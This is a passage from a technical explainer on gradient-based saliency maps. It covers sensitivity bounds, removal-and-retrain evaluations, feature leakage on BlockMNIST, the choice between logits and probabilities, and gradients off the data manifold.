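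As a more general defence, Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report the baseline and other assumptions with every map. They also cite a theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem actually concerns what a user can infer from methods that meet two requirements, completeness and linearity, and integrated gradients meets both.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the reply that contributions simply measure something else. It does so in a related dispute over Shapley values, which can conflict with a logical definition of which features are relevant to a prediction. The paper expresses doubt that any meaning given to the values would stop them from misleading decision-makers. That goes too far as a verdict on contributions in general, because "how much of the difference from the baseline came from this input?" is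 a clear question. But anyone who presents a contribution map or a gradient map should say what the reader may infer from it.

### Many small changes at once

Reading the gradient as an answer about small changes leaves open what counts as small. A change can be tiny in every pixel and still large for the image as a whole. Suppose each input value may change by at most ε. The first-order change in the score is the sum of each partial derivative g_i times its change ε_i, and

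|g₁ε₁ + … + g_dε_d| ≤ ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|).

The two sides are equal when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the score, up where g_i is positive and down where it is negative.

For a colour image with 150,528 values, an average absolute derivative of 0.001 and an ε of 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the bound is

150,528 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 0.59.

Changing a typical pixel value slightly would change the score by only about 0.000004. Taking it all the way from black to white would change the score by 0.001, if the slope held. But slight changes to all the pixels together can raise the score by 0.59 without a visible difference in the image. If the other classes' scores stayed fixed, that would raise a probability of 50% to about 64%.

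A saliency map shows how sensitivity compares between pixels, but not necessarily how large it is. If the software rescales the map to use the full range of brightness, multiplying every derivative by ten leaves the picture unchanged. An evenly grey map could come from a model that hardly responds to small changes or from one that a faint pattern could push into another class.

The calculation also shows that one backward pass gives a harmful combination of changes that random trials would probably miss. Suppose every derivative has size 0.001 and each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random. Most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.0015, which is 1/388 of the maximum (388 is roughly the square root of 150,528). Someone who tried thousands of random changes would probably conclude that the model was stable.

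The figure of 0.59 is only a first-order estimate. Moving every value by 1/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.5, far enough to cross many region boundaries in a typical ReLU network. The slopes may change along the way, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. Even for imperceptible changes, the gradient's estimate needs checking by applying the change and running the model.

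The gradient at one input doesn't show how quickly the slope changes, which determines how far the slope can be trusted. For f = x² at x = 1, the slope is 2, so the predicted change in f is twice the change in x. Raising x by 0.1 adds 0.21, close to the predicted 0.2, but raising x by 1 adds 3 instead of the predicted 2. In general, if the slope changes at a rate of at most L along a step of length r, the prediction is wrong by at most Lr²/2. Bounding the effect of a change of a given size therefore requires L as well as the gradient.

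*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes a broader argument of this kind about explanations of single predictions. It concludes that they give no tangible information about a complex decision function unless one also assumes that the function is simple or robust. A known limit on L would be one such assumption. Needing an assumption like this seriously restricts the modest reading of the gradient. The gradient is exact for infinitely small changes, but real changes are larger, and for those it gives a prediction whose accuracy depends on the network.

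### One input or the whole range

Engineers and environmental modellers faced the same limit long before saliency maps. Their field, sensitivity analysis, developed in the 1970s and 1980s, and Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position Paper* that machine learning redeveloped many of its methods without giving it full credit. In this field, local analysis examines the model at a single setting of its inputs, as the gradient does. Global analysis treats the inputs as random quantities, varies them together over their whole range, and measures how each one affects the output.

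The results can be very different. Let

f = x₁ + 20 ReLU(x₂ − 0.9),

with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient is (1, 0), so the model does not respond at all to small changes in x₂. Over the whole range, x₂ usually has no effect either, but in a tenth of cases it exceeds 0.9 and can add up to 2 to the output. The variance due to x₁ is about 0.083 and the variance due to x₂ about 0.123. A global analysis based on variance therefore attributes about 60% of the output's variation to x₂, which the local analysis ranks last.

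Averaging squared gradients over a dataset, as Kjems and colleagues did for brain scans, lies between these approaches, because each derivative is local but the average covers many inputs. Horel and colleagues tested this kind of average on simulated data in which the output included cos(X₁) + sin(X₂), with both variables centred on zero. The trained network's average sensitivities to X₁ and X₂ were about equal. But at the point where both variables are zero, the true function has a slope of 0 for X₁ and 1 for X₂.

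Global analysis has no single definition of importance either. Scholbeck and colleagues explain that an analyst first chooses a "setting", which defines importance for the task. In one setting, the analyst looks for the inputs that matter most. In another, the analyst looks for inputs that could be held constant with little effect. Choosing the question before the method makes it harder to present the result as an answer to a different question.

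A global result doesn't explain a single prediction, though. x₂ is the model's most important input over the whole range, but it contributes nothing to the score at (0.5, 0.5) relative to a zero baseline. It is below its threshold there, so its gradient is zero and setting x₂ to zero would leave the score at 0.5.

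## Whether large gradients mark the pixels a model relies on

The mathematics does not establish whether a trained network relies on the pixels with large gradients. This can be tested by removing those pixels and checking whether the network's performance drops more than when other pixels are removed.

### Scrambling regions in order of importance

Samek and colleagues divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the regions with a map. They then replaced the regions with random pixel values one after another, starting with the highest ranked, and recorded how the score fell. They call this region perturbation. If f₀ is the score of the intact image and f_k is the score after k replacements, a map's result on one image is

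[(f₀ − f₀) + (f₀ − f₁) + … + (f₀ − f_L)] / (L + 1),

which they average over all the images and call the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. A map does well if the score drops early. If two replacements take the score from 10 to 7 and then to 6, the result is (0 + 3 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.3. Replacing the same two regions in the opposite order might take the score from 10 to 9 and then to 6, which gives only 1.7.

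Samek and colleagues took 5,040 images each from ILSVRC2012, a part of ImageNet that shows objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. In each image, they replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They compared saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a random order, and deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's method for tracing a network's activity back to the pixels. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then the saliency maps. On SUN397, the saliency maps did worse than the random order.

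The saliency maps did better with the same network on MIT Places, where they clearly beat the random order, at least for the first regions. Samek and colleagues suggest this is because the network was trained on MIT Places photographs, while the SUN397 photographs lie outside its training range, where its slopes may be erratic. If so, the gradients on SUN397 may have correctly measured slopes that were themselves erratic.

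All five authors had helped to write the paper that introduced LRP, the method that did best in the test. They say that the test does not depend on LRP's rule for conserving relevance, and that they did not tune LRP's settings. They also argue that a good map should contain little clutter, and that LRP's maps compress into smaller files, averaging 154 kilobytes on SUN397 against 183 for the saliency maps. File size is weak evidence of a map's quality, because a blank map would compress best.

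Samek and colleagues themselves point out a more basic problem with the test, which is designed to find regions where almost any change destroys the prediction rather than to measure sensitivity to a change in one particular direction. Their result is good evidence that saliency maps predicted the effects of removal poorly in these networks, but it doesn't show that the gradients measured sensitivity incorrectly.

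### Removing pixels and retraining

A network may fail on a photograph with patches of random noise simply because the image looks like nothing in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the images' unfamiliar look caused about 63 of the 76 percentage points the original network lost.

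They therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, they replaced the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that the method ranked highest, in both the training and the test images. They trained five networks from scratch on each altered dataset and averaged their accuracy. The better a method is at finding informative pixels, the further the accuracy should fall. They compared each method with a random ranking and with a Sobel filter, which finds edges in the image without using the network.

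Plain gradients did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal on all three datasets (ImageNet, bird photographs and food photographs), and no better than the edge filter. Integrated gradients did about as badly, as did guided backpropagation, which drops negative values on the way back through the network. With 90% of the pixels removed, only 3.62 percentage points separated the three methods on ImageNet, so completeness gave integrated gradients no visible advantage.

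Hooker and colleagues got the worse-than-random result when they ranked pixels by the signed derivative, which put a pixel with a derivative of −5 behind a pixel with a derivative of 0, even though the first would be brighter on a saliency map. When they squared the derivatives, which puts pixels in the same order as the absolute values shown in the usual saliency map, the ranking did slightly better than random.

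Two other methods did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared computes the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image and averages the squares, and VarGrad takes the variance of the 15 gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad averages the gradients with their signs, so positive and negative values can cancel, and it did no better than a single gradient. Similar cancellation led researchers to square the derivatives in maps of brain activity. In Hooker and colleagues' example, the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Scattered removal leaves most pixels with intact neighbours, which in a photograph carry nearly the same information.

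### Comparing the highest-ranked pixels with the lowest

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, stated the assumption behind saliency maps in a testable form: inputs with larger gradient magnitudes are more relevant to the model's prediction than inputs with smaller ones. Hooker and colleagues had looked only at the highest-ranked inputs. Shah and colleagues tested the ranking itself by comparing the highest-ranked inputs with the lowest-ranked ones.

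For a given percentage k, they made one copy of the dataset that kept only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image and set the rest to zero. Another copy kept only the k% with the smallest gradients. They trained a new network on each copy and defined

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

A random ranking gives a DiffROAR of zero on average. If new networks reach 70% accuracy with the top fifth of the pixels and 75% with the bottom fifth, DiffROAR is −5 percentage points, which means the pixels with small gradients were more useful. As k approaches 100%, the two copies share most of their pixels, so the difference must shrink.

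| Data | Network | DiffROAR after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive for every k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | Near zero for most k |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% |

For the two ResNets, then, the dark pixels in a saliency map distinguished the classes better than the bright ones. Adversarially trained networks, which learn from inputs perturbed to raise their error, had positive values on all four datasets, and these values rose with the size of the perturbations used in training.

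At k = 20%, three other convolutional networks scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, compared with about 15 after adversarial training. Overall, the gradients of convolutional networks with ordinary training ranked pixels about as well as chance, and sometimes worse. The negative result is not universal, because the gradients of a fully connected network on house numbers ranked pixels usefully.

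Shah and colleagues also tried flipping the sign of each derivative where the input value was negative, which gives the result the same sign as gradient times input. When fewer than half the pixels were kept, ranking them by this signed value worked better than ranking them by absolute value for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It therefore seems to help to know whether a pixel's current value pushed the score up or down, as those who explain scores by contributions would expect.

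### Gradients on an empty block

Nobody knows for certain which pixels of a real photograph a network uses, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they controlled where the information was. Each image stacks two 28-by-28-pixel blocks vertically. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same square pattern of lines and has no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

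Networks learned this task with 99.99% accuracy. Setting the null block to zero left their predictions unchanged on almost every image. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks, both a fully connected one and a ResNet-18, were large in the null block as well as in the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was marking places where a digit might have been. They tested this by moving the digit to the top block in every image and training new networks. The lower block still contained its pattern, but the gradients there largely disappeared. They call the effect feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image marks places that carry the signal in other images. They found it again with 2s and 4s, with 3s and 7s, and with all ten digits. They also ruled out that the gradients were left over from the random initial weights, because the trained networks' gradients were at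 least ten times as large as the initial ones and uncorrelated with them.

A convolutional network can fail to recognise a digit that appears in a new position. Networks trained with the digit at the top were right only about 55% of the time when it was at the bottom, so they had learned to use the digit's position as well as its appearance.

Suppose the image has a 0 at the top. In half the training images the lower block decided the class, so the network has learned to respond to strokes there, and faint traces of a 1 across the pattern could lower the score for 0. A large gradient in the lower block correctly reflects this sensitivity, but concluding that the pattern is why the network answered 0 would still be wrong. Shah and colleagues accept that the leakage seems natural in hindsight, but point out that someone looking for the relevant parts of this image would think the pattern was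 one of them.

Shah and colleagues found the same problem with methods designed to measure contributions. They tested integrated gradients and LRP on the same networks, along with guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus's method of covering one patch at a time. All five highlighted the null block, and for the ResNet-18, LRP sometimes highlighted only the null block.

The occlusion maps are the most surprising, because they compare actual outputs of the network. If covering part of the pattern changed the score, the network was responding to the pattern, even though removing the whole block rarely changed the label. This could happen if parts of the pattern cancel. If one line adds 1 to the score and another subtracts 1, covering either line changes the score, but covering both leaves it unchanged. A map that marks both lines would then be accurate for each line,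 although the block as a whole contributed nothing.

### A theorem about leakage

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the dataset. Each input consists of d blocks, and its label y is 1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first d/2, contains the signal yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block contains noise of length at most η, and the last d/2 blocks contain only noise.

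The theorem is about networks with one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. By an earlier result of Chizat and Bach, if gradient descent converges for such a network, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier, which makes the lowest score in favour of a correct label as high as possible for weights of a given size. Theorem 1 states that if η < 1/(10d), there is a maximum-margin classifier for which, on every input, the gradient of the training loss

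- has the same nonzero length on each of the first d/2 blocks, and
- is zero on each of the last d/2 blocks.

The loss here depends on the input only through the score, so its gradient is a multiple of the score's gradient and shows the same pattern. The gradient correctly rules out places that never carry a signal, but it doesn't show which of the other places carries the signal in this input.

With ten blocks of one number each, no noise and u = 1, every input has a 1 or a −1 in one of the first five positions and zeros everywhere else. If s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, the classifier constructed in the proof works out as

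f = [ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s)] / (2√24),

which equals s/√24, or about 0.204s, whenever s lies between −1 and 1. Take the input with x₃ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, which has a score of 0.204.

| | x₃ = 1 | x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅ (each 0) | x₆ to x₁₀ (each 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial derivative | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.204 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal effect | 0.204 | 0 | 0 |

(This input lies exactly on the edge of a linear region. The derivatives in the table apply when s decreases. They are half as large when s increases, but the first five are equal in either case.)

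The equal derivatives measure sensitivity correctly. Lowering x₁ from 0 to −0.1 reduces the score by 0.0204, as much as lowering x₃ from 1 to 0.9, and setting x₁ to −1 would cancel the signal completely. But the derivatives misrepresent the evidence, because only x₃ holds a signal and the zeros in the other four positions added nothing to the score. Multiplying each derivative by its input singles out x₃. This works less well in BlockMNIST, because the pattern in the null block also has bright pixels.

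On these inputs the classifier behaves like a linear model, so the arithmetic is the same as in the linear example at the start. The theorem adds that training can produce this behaviour even when the network is flexible enough to avoid it. Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on this data. After ordinary training, the gradient was equal on all five positions. When they trained networks of the same design adversarially, the gradients were large only at the position with the signal. Both kinds of network classified every test input correctly. The proof shows that at least one maximum-margin classifier leaks, but not that all of them do.

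### What removal tests measure

BlockMNIST is convincing because its designers chose where to put the information in each image. With photographs, researchers have to infer where the information is from what happens after they remove pixels, and each way of removing them can distort the result.

The value used to replace removed pixels can by itself decide whether a method looks useful. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in the order given by each map and averaged the model's confidence as they did so, so a lower average is better. In some runs they painted over the patches, and in others they used attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the transformer's calculation. The three methods below all combine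 gradients with activity or attention inside the network. The study did not test plain input gradients.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

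Every method looked about as good as a random order with black patches, but the same maps did far better than random with attention masking. The "black" was darker than anything in the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think such extreme values disrupt the model's output wherever they appear. They conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their figures support this less well, since the same two methods led every time and their confidence intervals overlapped. The gap between the methods and random order changed most. If a method does no better than random in a test without retraining, the choice of replacement may therefore be the reason. The study used one model, which was right on only 57% of test cases.

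The result can also depend on how high the score was to begin with. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) trained two networks to detect the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from pictures of single heartbeats, one in colour and one in black and white. They altered the regions that each map marked as important and measured the fall in the predicted risk. With plain gradients, the median fall was 0.626 for the colour network, almost the same as the 0.628 with integrated gradients, but only 0.023 for the black-and-white network.

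This result depends heavily on the risk each network predicted, so it is weak evidence that the gradient explains one network well and the other hardly at all. The black-and-white network had missed most of the at-risk heartbeats, and a predicted risk of 2% can't fall by more than two percentage points. Across methods, the result had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.96 with the predicted risk. Among the 20 heartbeats that both networks classified correctly, the colour network lost its advantage, and for plain gradients the difference reversed. The at-risk heartbeats came from only 17 people at the first visit and seven at the second, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the problem would affect any test that measures a drop in probability.

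Retraining addresses the problem of unfamiliar images but introduces another error, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. Suppose a map marks exactly the strokes of a white digit on a black background. If a tester replaces those strokes with grey, a grey digit remains. A new network will learn to read it, so accuracy will hardly fall and the perfect map will appear useless. Poolpol and colleagues mention later research that found fixed replacement values can distort ROAR-style results and proposed more natural-looking replacements. Shah and colleagues got the same DiffROAR results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros. The choice of zero therefore probably doesn't explain their results, but a new network could still recognise the outline of a noisy area.

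Reviewers of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* for NeurIPS (2019) raised the more fundamental objection that ROAR measures the accuracy of new models, while people use saliency maps to ask how the model they have makes its decisions. One reviewer asked about a network that classifies digits by an identifying mark in the corner of the image. An accurate map would highlight the corner. If the corner were removed, a new network would learn to recognise the digit itself, so ROAR would give the accurate map a poor score.

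Hooker and colleagues' test on artificial data shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. They generated cases with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the class, and fitted a linear model. They then removed inputs in what they call the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining it stayed level until the 12 were gone. They present the retrained result as the correct assessment of a bad ranking.

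But a linear model's output can't depend on an input that has a weight of zero, so the original model must have been using some of the 12. The formula for the data suggests that the uninformative inputs help the model subtract a random disturbance that all 16 inputs share, like the suppressor variables discussed earlier. ROAR correctly showed that the ranking was a bad guide to where the information was, but the ranking was a better guide to what the original model relied on than the ROAR result implies.

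Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That inference is reasonable, but with plain gradients accuracy dropped too little, which can also happen when other pixels carry the same information. To detect such redundancy, Hooker and colleagues remove pixels in several stages and look for a sudden fall in accuracy. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the new networks learn the same features as the old one, which is why they turned to BlockMNIST.

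### Coarse maps and fine detail

The NeurIPS reviewers also suspected that ROAR favours coarse maps. When a map marks a whole area, ROAR removes every pixel in it, including neighbours that carry similar information. Those neighbours stay in place if the map marks only single pixels, even when these are exactly the pixels the network uses. The reviewers suggested adding Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network and enlarges it to the size of the image.

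*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran this comparison on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM and two methods that first prune the network down to the units important for one image did much better than the others, including integrated gradients. This is consistent with the reviewers' suspicion, but it would also happen if Grad-CAM were the better method. In Hutchinson and colleagues' test, which involved no retraining, Grad-CAM had a median result of only 0.003 for the colour network. They attribute this to its coarseness, which is poorly suited to the thin line of a heart trace. A method's rank in one removal test is evidently a poor guide to its rank on another kind of image.

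Whether scattered gradients are a defect depends on where the scatter comes from. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that much of it comes from the network. They measured the scatter in a map by its "expected frequency", an average that is higher when more of the map consists of fine detail, and trained networks that differed only in how sharply their units switch on. On a set of ImageNet photographs, the gradients of an ordinary ReLU network had an expected frequency of 0.390, and those of a network with smoother units had 0.202 (both multiplied by 10,000). Changing the units nearly halved the expected frequency, which should not have happened if the scatter were just an error in the maps.

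SmoothGrad lowered the ReLU network's figure from 0.390 to 0.286. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as a loss of faithfulness, because the smoothed map describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. SmoothGrad made almost no difference for the network with smooth units. In their view, people who find gradient maps too noisy should train a smoother network instead of blurring the map.

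This supports the gradient as an accurate description of sensitivity, but not the assumption that Shah and colleagues tested. Mehrpanah and colleagues define faithfulness as closeness to the gradient, so the plain gradient is perfectly faithful by definition, even on a BlockMNIST image where half of the gradient lies on the empty block.

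## How the choice of output changes the gradient, and what predictions leave open

A classifier has several outputs, so it has more than one input gradient. One can differentiate a class's score, its probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the margin by which its score exceeds another class's. These gradients can give different maps for the same image. Some of the maps can also change completely while every prediction stays the same, so they may not describe the classifier's decisions at all.

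### Four outputs and their gradients

Softmax computes the probability of class c from the scores as p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_k). Taking logarithms gives log p_c = s_c − log Σ exp(s_k), and differentiating gives

∇log p_c = ∇s_c − Σ p_k ∇s_k,

where the sum runs over all the classes, including c. The derivative of log p_c is the derivative of p_c divided by p_c, so

∇p_c = p_c (∇s_c − Σ p_k ∇s_k).

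The gradient of the probability depends on how much more the class's own score responds to a pixel than all the scores do on average, so a pixel that raises every score equally has a derivative of zero.

Take two classes with s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = x₂ − x₁, at the input (1, 1).

| Output | Value | Derivative for x₁ | Derivative for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score s₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability p₁ | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0 |
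| Log-probability log p₁ | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Difference s₁ − s₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Only the score's gradient marks x₂, which raises both scores and so doesn't help the network choose between the classes. The other three gradients point in the same direction, so they would give identical maps after rescaling. With more than two classes, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability still point in the same direction, because they differ only by the factor p_c, but the difference between two scores ignores the other classes.

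Separating class c from the rest of the sum shows what happens when the network is confident:

∇p_c = p_c (1 − p_c) (∇s_c − Σ α_k ∇s_k),

where the sum now leaves out c, and α_k is class k's share of the remaining probability. The factor p_c(1 − p_c) is 0.105 at a probability of 0.88, about 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. At (4, 4), for instance, the scores in the example are 8 and 0, and the derivative of p₁ for x₁ has fallen from 0.21 to 0.0007. The gradient of s₁ − s₂ is still (2, 0). The shrinking does not reorder the pixels within an image, but it makes maps of different images hard to compare.

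Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores for a different reason. The probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to concentrate on the class in question. They gave this reason for a related method, which generates an image that maximises a class's score. Maximising the probability instead produced less clear images.

That is a good reason for someone who wants to see what the network associates with dogs, but explaining why it answered "dog" and not "wolf" requires the wolf's score as well. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) point out that features important for one class may also matter for others, and propose explaining the probability instead of the score.

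In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the original paper's experiments. They changed each pixel of ImageNet photographs by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the signs of different gradients to set the direction. In nine networks, following the score's gradient mainly raised the score, while following the gradient of the contrast between classes raised the probability and the accuracy. Calculus predicts this difference, and the experiments show that it is large enough to matter in real networks.

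A second test used Grad-CAM maps of a network that identifies bird species. Eriksson and colleagues took photographs in which the runner-up species had a probability above 10%, kept the areas that the maps marked as favouring that species, and blurred the rest. The runner-up's share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with maps of the score, and to 0.76 with maps of the probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives a reason for the larger rise. The Grad-CAM map of a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the class's own score map and those of the other classes, so areas that support a rival are left out.

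### Changing the map without changing a prediction

A more serious objection to explaining a single score is that its gradient can change even when the predicted probabilities don't. Suppose the scores for two classes are 2 and 0, so that the first class has a probability of 0.88, and neither score uses pixel x₅. If we add 10x₅ to both scores and x₅ is 0.3, they become 5 and 3, and the probability is still 0.88. But the first score's derivative with respect to x₅ has gone from 0 to 10, which makes x₅ by far the brightest pixel on the saliency map.

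The same holds for any function g(x) added to every score. The factor exp(g) cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax, so the probabilities don't change, but the gradient of each score changes by ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, show in a trained image classifier that such a change can badly distort Grad-CAM maps of the scores without changing the predictions or the maps of the probabilities.

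The objection applies equally to contributions. In the altered network, x₅ contributes 3 to the first score against a black baseline. Blacking it out lowers that score by 3 but does not change the probability. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that removal tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the score.

The objection does not apply to an output that stays the same when g is added to every score. Such outputs include the probability, the log-probability, the difference between two scores, and a score minus the average of all the scores. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour the probability. The usual training loss is −log p_c for the correct class, so the gradient of p_c alone determines how a pixel affects the loss, while working this out from scores would require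 the gradients of all of them. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which may work better with scores because the probability's gradient shrinks. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also reports that gradient methods located features better when they explained scores.

A defender of scores can reply that, although someone could add a large common term to all of a network's scores, training is unlikely to produce one. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to score k is p_k − t_k, where t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the classes' weight vectors in the final layer. The average stays at its random starting value, which with 1,000 classes is only about 1/32 as long as a typical starting vector. Consistent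 with this, Eriksson and colleagues found that a Grad-CAM map hardly changed when they subtracted the average of the other classes' maps, which would have removed a large common term.

The reply gives more reason to trust score gradients in ordinary networks, but even if it is right, the predictions do not determine those gradients. Two models with exactly the same probabilities at every possible input also have the same probability gradients, but a near match does not guarantee this. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a small, rapid oscillation, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10.

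The predicted labels determine even less about the gradient. If x₅ lies between 0 and 1, multiplying the difference s₁ − s₂ by 1 + 10x₅ never changes its sign, so the labels stay the same. But where the difference is 2 and x₅ is 0, the derivative with respect to x₅ goes from 0 to 20. The labels fix the direction of the difference's gradient only at the decision boundary, where the difference is zero.

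### Scores as a model of images

If score gradients can be almost anything, it is puzzling that they so often resemble the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images look like. They treat exp(s_i(x)), divided by a constant Z, as the probability density of getting image x together with class i. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax probabilities exactly, so this reading is always available. Since Z doesn't depend on the image,

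∇log p(x | class i) = ∇s_i(x).

On this reading, the gradient of the dog score shows which small changes would make the picture more typical of dog pictures. Adding 10x₅ to both scores implies that images with a white x₅ are about 22,000 times as common as images with a black one, in both classes. This changes how common each image is under the model but not the class the model assigns to it, and ordinary training checks only the class.

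Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that gradients look like objects when this implicit model is close to the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version with score matching, which fits the gradient of a log density to that of the data, another with the reverse objective, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by starting from random inputs and following each network's gradient uphill, and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

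| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. They were noisiest after the reverse training and looked most like objects after score matching or the gradient penalty. This supports the hypothesis, though the penalty did at least as well as score matching without training the network to model the distribution of images. The exact ranking means little, because other settings of score matching gave results from 41% to 86% in networks with accuracies above 70%.

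Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's average value and measured the remaining accuracy. The ordinary network kept more of its accuracy when they chose the pixels using gradients from the score-matched or penalised network than when they used its own gradients. They take this as evidence that the other networks' gradients explain the ordinary network better. But a gradient map from another network cannot reveal anything specific to the ordinary one. The map more likely works because it reflects where the objects are, which would help with any competent classifier.

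The hypothesis is weakest for the ordinary networks it was meant to explain. The ordinary network's implicit model assigned higher probability to noisy images than to real ones, so it was not a good model of images. Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why normal training would align the implicit model's distribution with that of real images. They advise practitioners to avoid score gradients, or to use networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

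### Directions without data

Whichever output we choose, its gradient can depend on how the network behaves where there are no data. Suppose x₂ is a corner pixel that is black, or 0, in every image anyone has collected. Let f be the difference between two scores. Networks with score differences f and f + 100x₂ then give the same probabilities on every training and test image, so no test of their predictions on those images can distinguish them. Their derivatives with respect to x₂ still differ by 100. Both derivatives are correct, because the second network's output would change if someone lit up the corner.

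Gradient times input is safe here because x₂ is zero, but it is not safe in general. If two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, always have the same brightness, f = x₁ and f = 51x₁ − 50x₂ agree on all the data. At (1, 1) both functions give 1, but the gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (51, −50) for the second. With a black baseline, the contributions have these same values.

Many researchers think real images lie near a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values, called the data manifold. A small step along the surface leads to another realistic image, such as a digit with a slightly thicker stroke, while a step off it leads to an unrealistic one, such as a digit with faint static. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proved that for any classifier there is another that agrees with it everywhere on such a surface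 but has an arbitrary gradient in the directions leading off it. Nearly all directions lead off the surface, so a classifier's predictions on the surface leave most of its gradient undetermined.

Random starting weights can fill these free directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks with one hidden layer whose data lie on a flat subspace. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, which have no component across the subspace, so the weights in those directions keep their starting values. With high probability, the length of the gradient across the subspace is at least

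√(kℓ / 2md),

where k of the m hidden units are on and ℓ of the d input dimensions contain no data. If half the units are on and 90% of the dimensions are empty, this is about 0.47. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce it.

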